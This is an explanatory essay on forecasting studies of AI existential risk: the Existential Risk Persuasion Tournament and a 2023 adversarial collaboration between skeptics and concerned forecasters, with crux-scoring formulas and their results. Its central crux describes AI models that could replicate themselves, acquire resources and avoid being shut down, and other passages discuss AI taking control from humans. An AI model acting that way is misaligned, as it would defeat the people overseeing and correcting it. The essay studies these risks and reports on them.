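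One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. This is a reasonable worry because experts and superforecasters spent the second stage in separate groups, and Myers and Bishop's students became more extreme after talking with like-minded peers. If the same had happened here, the experts' forecasts should have risen and the superforecasters' should have fallen, but both fell, and the experts' fell further. The experts may still have become more worried in the second stage and less worried later, but we would need figures for each stage to tell.

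Critics have also objected to the choice of experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger agreed that the experts were a convenience sample, but he thought the bias could go in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told him they declined because they didn't take the risks seriously. Selection is a good reason not to treat 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general. It explains the initial gap between the groups better than it explains why months of argument did so little to close it, although people with a long-standing commitment to a view may be harder to persuade.

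The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, commissioned reviews of the 2023 report. It later used an AI model to compare that report with the journal article. According to that comparison, the researchers had not implemented several major suggestions, including requests for further statistical metrics and inference. Those requests seem reasonable, given the doubts about the one significant change in AI forecasts.

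### What the first resolved questions show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers (counting each question's different dates and versions separately). The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

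On AI progress the experts did clearly better. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
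| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This favors the experts, although the four outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models and so are weaker evidence than four separate tests. The experts' faith in new technology made them less accurate than the superforecasters on carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

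The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, which means readers cannot use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. Karger had partly expected this. When he compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, their short-run forecasts were much alike, so the early results could do little to show which third was right about 2100.

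Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over the typical individual, a large gain and far bigger than any difference between the groups. Combining forecasts helps only if they differ, as the three-person example showed. Karger said that the short-run results he reported used participants' final forecasts. If the accuracy study did the same, then participants still had plenty of useful disagreement after months of discussion, which may be evidence that herding was limited. Even the median was no more accurate than extending the current trend.

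None of this shows whether discussion made the forecasts better or worse. The obvious test is to compare the accuracy of the median forecast before and after the debate, using people who answered the same short-run questions both times, but nobody appears to have published this comparison. Karger said the tournament collected too few early answers on the short-run questions even to measure convergence, because many participants got to those questions only later. The XPT also had no control group of forecasters who kept working alone, so any improvement might have come from four more months of news. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, but most of those probabilities were so close to zero that the outcomes will probably reveal little about whether the early or late forecasts were more accurate.

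## Did longer, moderated debate in 2023 bring the two sides closer?

The XPT may have ended in stalemate because participants debated too many subjects too briefly. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller study on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight weeks of debate about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the end, the two sides' median forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150.

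### Who took part

FRI chose 11 "skeptics" from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the 11 "concerned" participants, FRI looked for people likely to put that chance above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

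The skeptics read introductory material on AI risk, and most attended three question sessions with specialists, including one from DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning nearer-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls. Participants also debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

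### Who changed their forecast

| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typo and one made no change. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction.

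Six participants on the concerned side lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave a reason from outside the study. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three thought governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. If they had kept their original forecasts, the concerned median would have stayed at 25%. So by the participants' own accounts, the skeptics' arguments don't explain any of the fall in the median.

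Discussion changed a few individual forecasts. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes control without killing everyone. A skeptic raised theirs from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of worry about a period when AI systems are gaining control but aren't yet clearly superior to humans. In the clearest case of herding, another skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, but still finished at 0.02%, down from 0.1% at the start.

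### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For each crux $C$, they estimated how likely it was and how likely the catastrophe $U$ would be if $C$ happened. Those two numbers and a person's original forecast of $U$ imply how likely they should think $U$ is if $C$ doesn't happen.

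Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect the answer to improve their forecast. They used a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

$$\mathrm{VOI} = P(C)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U|C),P(U)\big) + P(\neg C)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(U|\neg C),P(U)\big)$$

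For example, someone who puts the catastrophe at 25% might find a crux with a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The first change has a divergence of 0.0536 and the second 0.0025, so the crux's VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. That is about 5% of the VOI of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.244.

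The median concerned participant's best question was about that good. The median skeptic's best question was worth nearly 10% as much as an oracle, but an oracle is worth much less to someone who is already almost sure of the answer.

Skeptics also can't expect to change their minds very much, as a matter of arithmetic. A coherent forecast equals the average of the forecasts you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold them. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks there is a probability $q$ of rising to 1% by 2030, and of otherwise ending up at some lower forecast $r$. Then

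$$0.1\% = q \times 1\% + (1-q) \times r.$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ can't be more than 10%, and it reaches 10% only if the skeptic's forecast would otherwise drop to zero. One participant ran into this problem on a call during the study, when they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They then realized their forecast must already be too low and multiplied it by ten.

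### The crux that would narrow the gap most

To find questions that would bring two people together, the researchers used a second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD). They measured the disagreement $D$ between two forecasts by adding the divergence in both directions, $\mathrm{KL}(a,b)+\mathrm{KL}(b,a)$, and then compared the disagreement now with the disagreement they would expect once the crux had an answer:

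$$\mathrm{VOD} = D_{\text{now}} - \big[c\,D_{C} + (1-c)\,D_{\neg C}\big]$$

Here $c$ is the pair's combined probability for the crux, which the researchers calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive VOD means the pair should expect to disagree less, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

The best question by this measure was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting both the quick and the in-depth versions, this was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. These are the forecasts of the median pair, under the pseudonyms that the researchers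 gave them:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The pair's combined probability of a "yes" is about 22%, which gives an expected drop in disagreement of 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into a gap that shrinks from 22.7 points to 21.5. (Simply averaging the two possible gaps gives about 21.7.)

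Even this small gain depends entirely on Yael becoming less worried if 2030 arrives without the dangerous abilities. A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, for the same reason that a skeptic at 0.1% can't expect to become alarmed. On Yael's own probabilities, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It shrinks in the calculation only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely, which lowers the combined probability.

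Pairs also vary widely around the median. The same question would remove 23% of the disagreement for another pair, while a few pairs would move further apart. Some concerned participants would find a "yes" reassuring, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

### Why they still disagreed

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the two sides still disagreed. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for their opponents mostly matched the opponents' own. The researchers' report calls this "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems right, partly because people can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study also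 pointed out that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The two sides had different expectations for the next few years. The median concerned participant gave the METR question a 25% chance of a "yes" and the median skeptic gave it 1%. But no single question resolving by 2030 accounted for much of the disagreement about 2100. On several popular topics, such as whether AI would speed up US economic growth or whether the government would require safety tests, the answer would not have changed the forecast of the median person on either side. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, so a combination of events might matter much more than any one of them.

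The two sides were closer in their longer-run expectations. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic not until 2450. Skeptics thought that robotics would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

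At one participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| Severe harm from AI | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians, so the periods needn't add up to the total.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the finding that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The longer period explains only part of the agreement. For the period before 2100, the wider definition of catastrophe alone reduces the ratio between the two sides' forecasts from more than 150 to less than 5, largely because skeptics thought AI was much more likely to make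 life miserable than to kill everyone. The agreement also doesn't show that debate worked, because the researchers had no earlier answers to compare it with.

The two sides also trusted different kinds of argument. Skeptics tended to say that extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong, and that such chains are rare, while concerned participants tended to say that survival would require a long chain of things to go right. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the concerned side was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, so the difference may come from the position people were defending rather than from how they usually think. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned side's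 failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument isn't good enough. The second reader has a point, but the forecasters earned those records on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

Each side's most informative question was also about what its own kind of expert would come to believe. For the skeptics, it was whether the XPT's superforecasters would raise their median for AI extinction to at least 5% by 2030. For the concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. That question was the most divisive crux, with a VOD equal to a 10% increase in disagreement for the median pair.

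Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating their peers' views as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable and isn't herding, but it makes agreement harder to reach. If people respond mainly to experts on their own side, each side can wait for its own experts to change their views first.

### Objections to the study

FRI chose the skeptics in a way that made persuasion less likely. They had all taken part in the XPT and still put the risk below 1%, so the study excluded anyone whom months of argument in 2022 had already persuaded. The concerned participants came largely through a funder and a community that take AI risk seriously. The results are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to change committed people's minds than of how discussion would affect undecided forecasters.

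With only 11 people on each side, one person changing their mind can shift a median. The researchers tested their ranking of the cruxes by repeatedly resampling the participants and found that, for the skeptics, much of the order was noise. The study also had no control group of similar people who followed the news for two months without debating, and such a group might have lowered its forecasts just as much.

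The crux scores depend on people knowing how they would respond to future events, and some evidence suggests they don't. One question concerned two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their forecast to 37%. When the same group spent about an hour on the question, the median answer was 17%, which is lower than their forecast without any disaster. Concerned participants also often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because of policy news.

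Limited movement is not unusual in adversarial collaborations. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Those scholars could often run new studies to test their disagreement, whereas FRI's participants mostly had to rely on arguments. FRI's study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with a subtitle that referred to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

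### What later evidence could show

The METR question can't resolve as "no" before the end of 2030. A "yes" could come earlier, but only if evaluators established all three abilities in realistic conditions, so advances in coding or hacking alone wouldn't be enough. Participants disagreed about what would count. One skeptic thought models might meet the conditions "in an underwhelming way".

Breakthroughs in mathematics wouldn't bring the two sides much closer either. Another of the 2023 questions asked whether, by 2030, AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, the Collatz conjecture, or one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant only 10%, so the skeptics didn't always expect less of AI. Given a "yes", the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% and the median concerned participant's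 was 20%, almost exactly where the two groups finished in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress and other long-term problems, according to *About FRI*. Panelists could agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about catastrophe. In 2023, both sides thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of the chance that it would destroy humanity differed more than a hundredfold. If the two sides' forecasts do move closer, the cause could be news about AI rather than debate.
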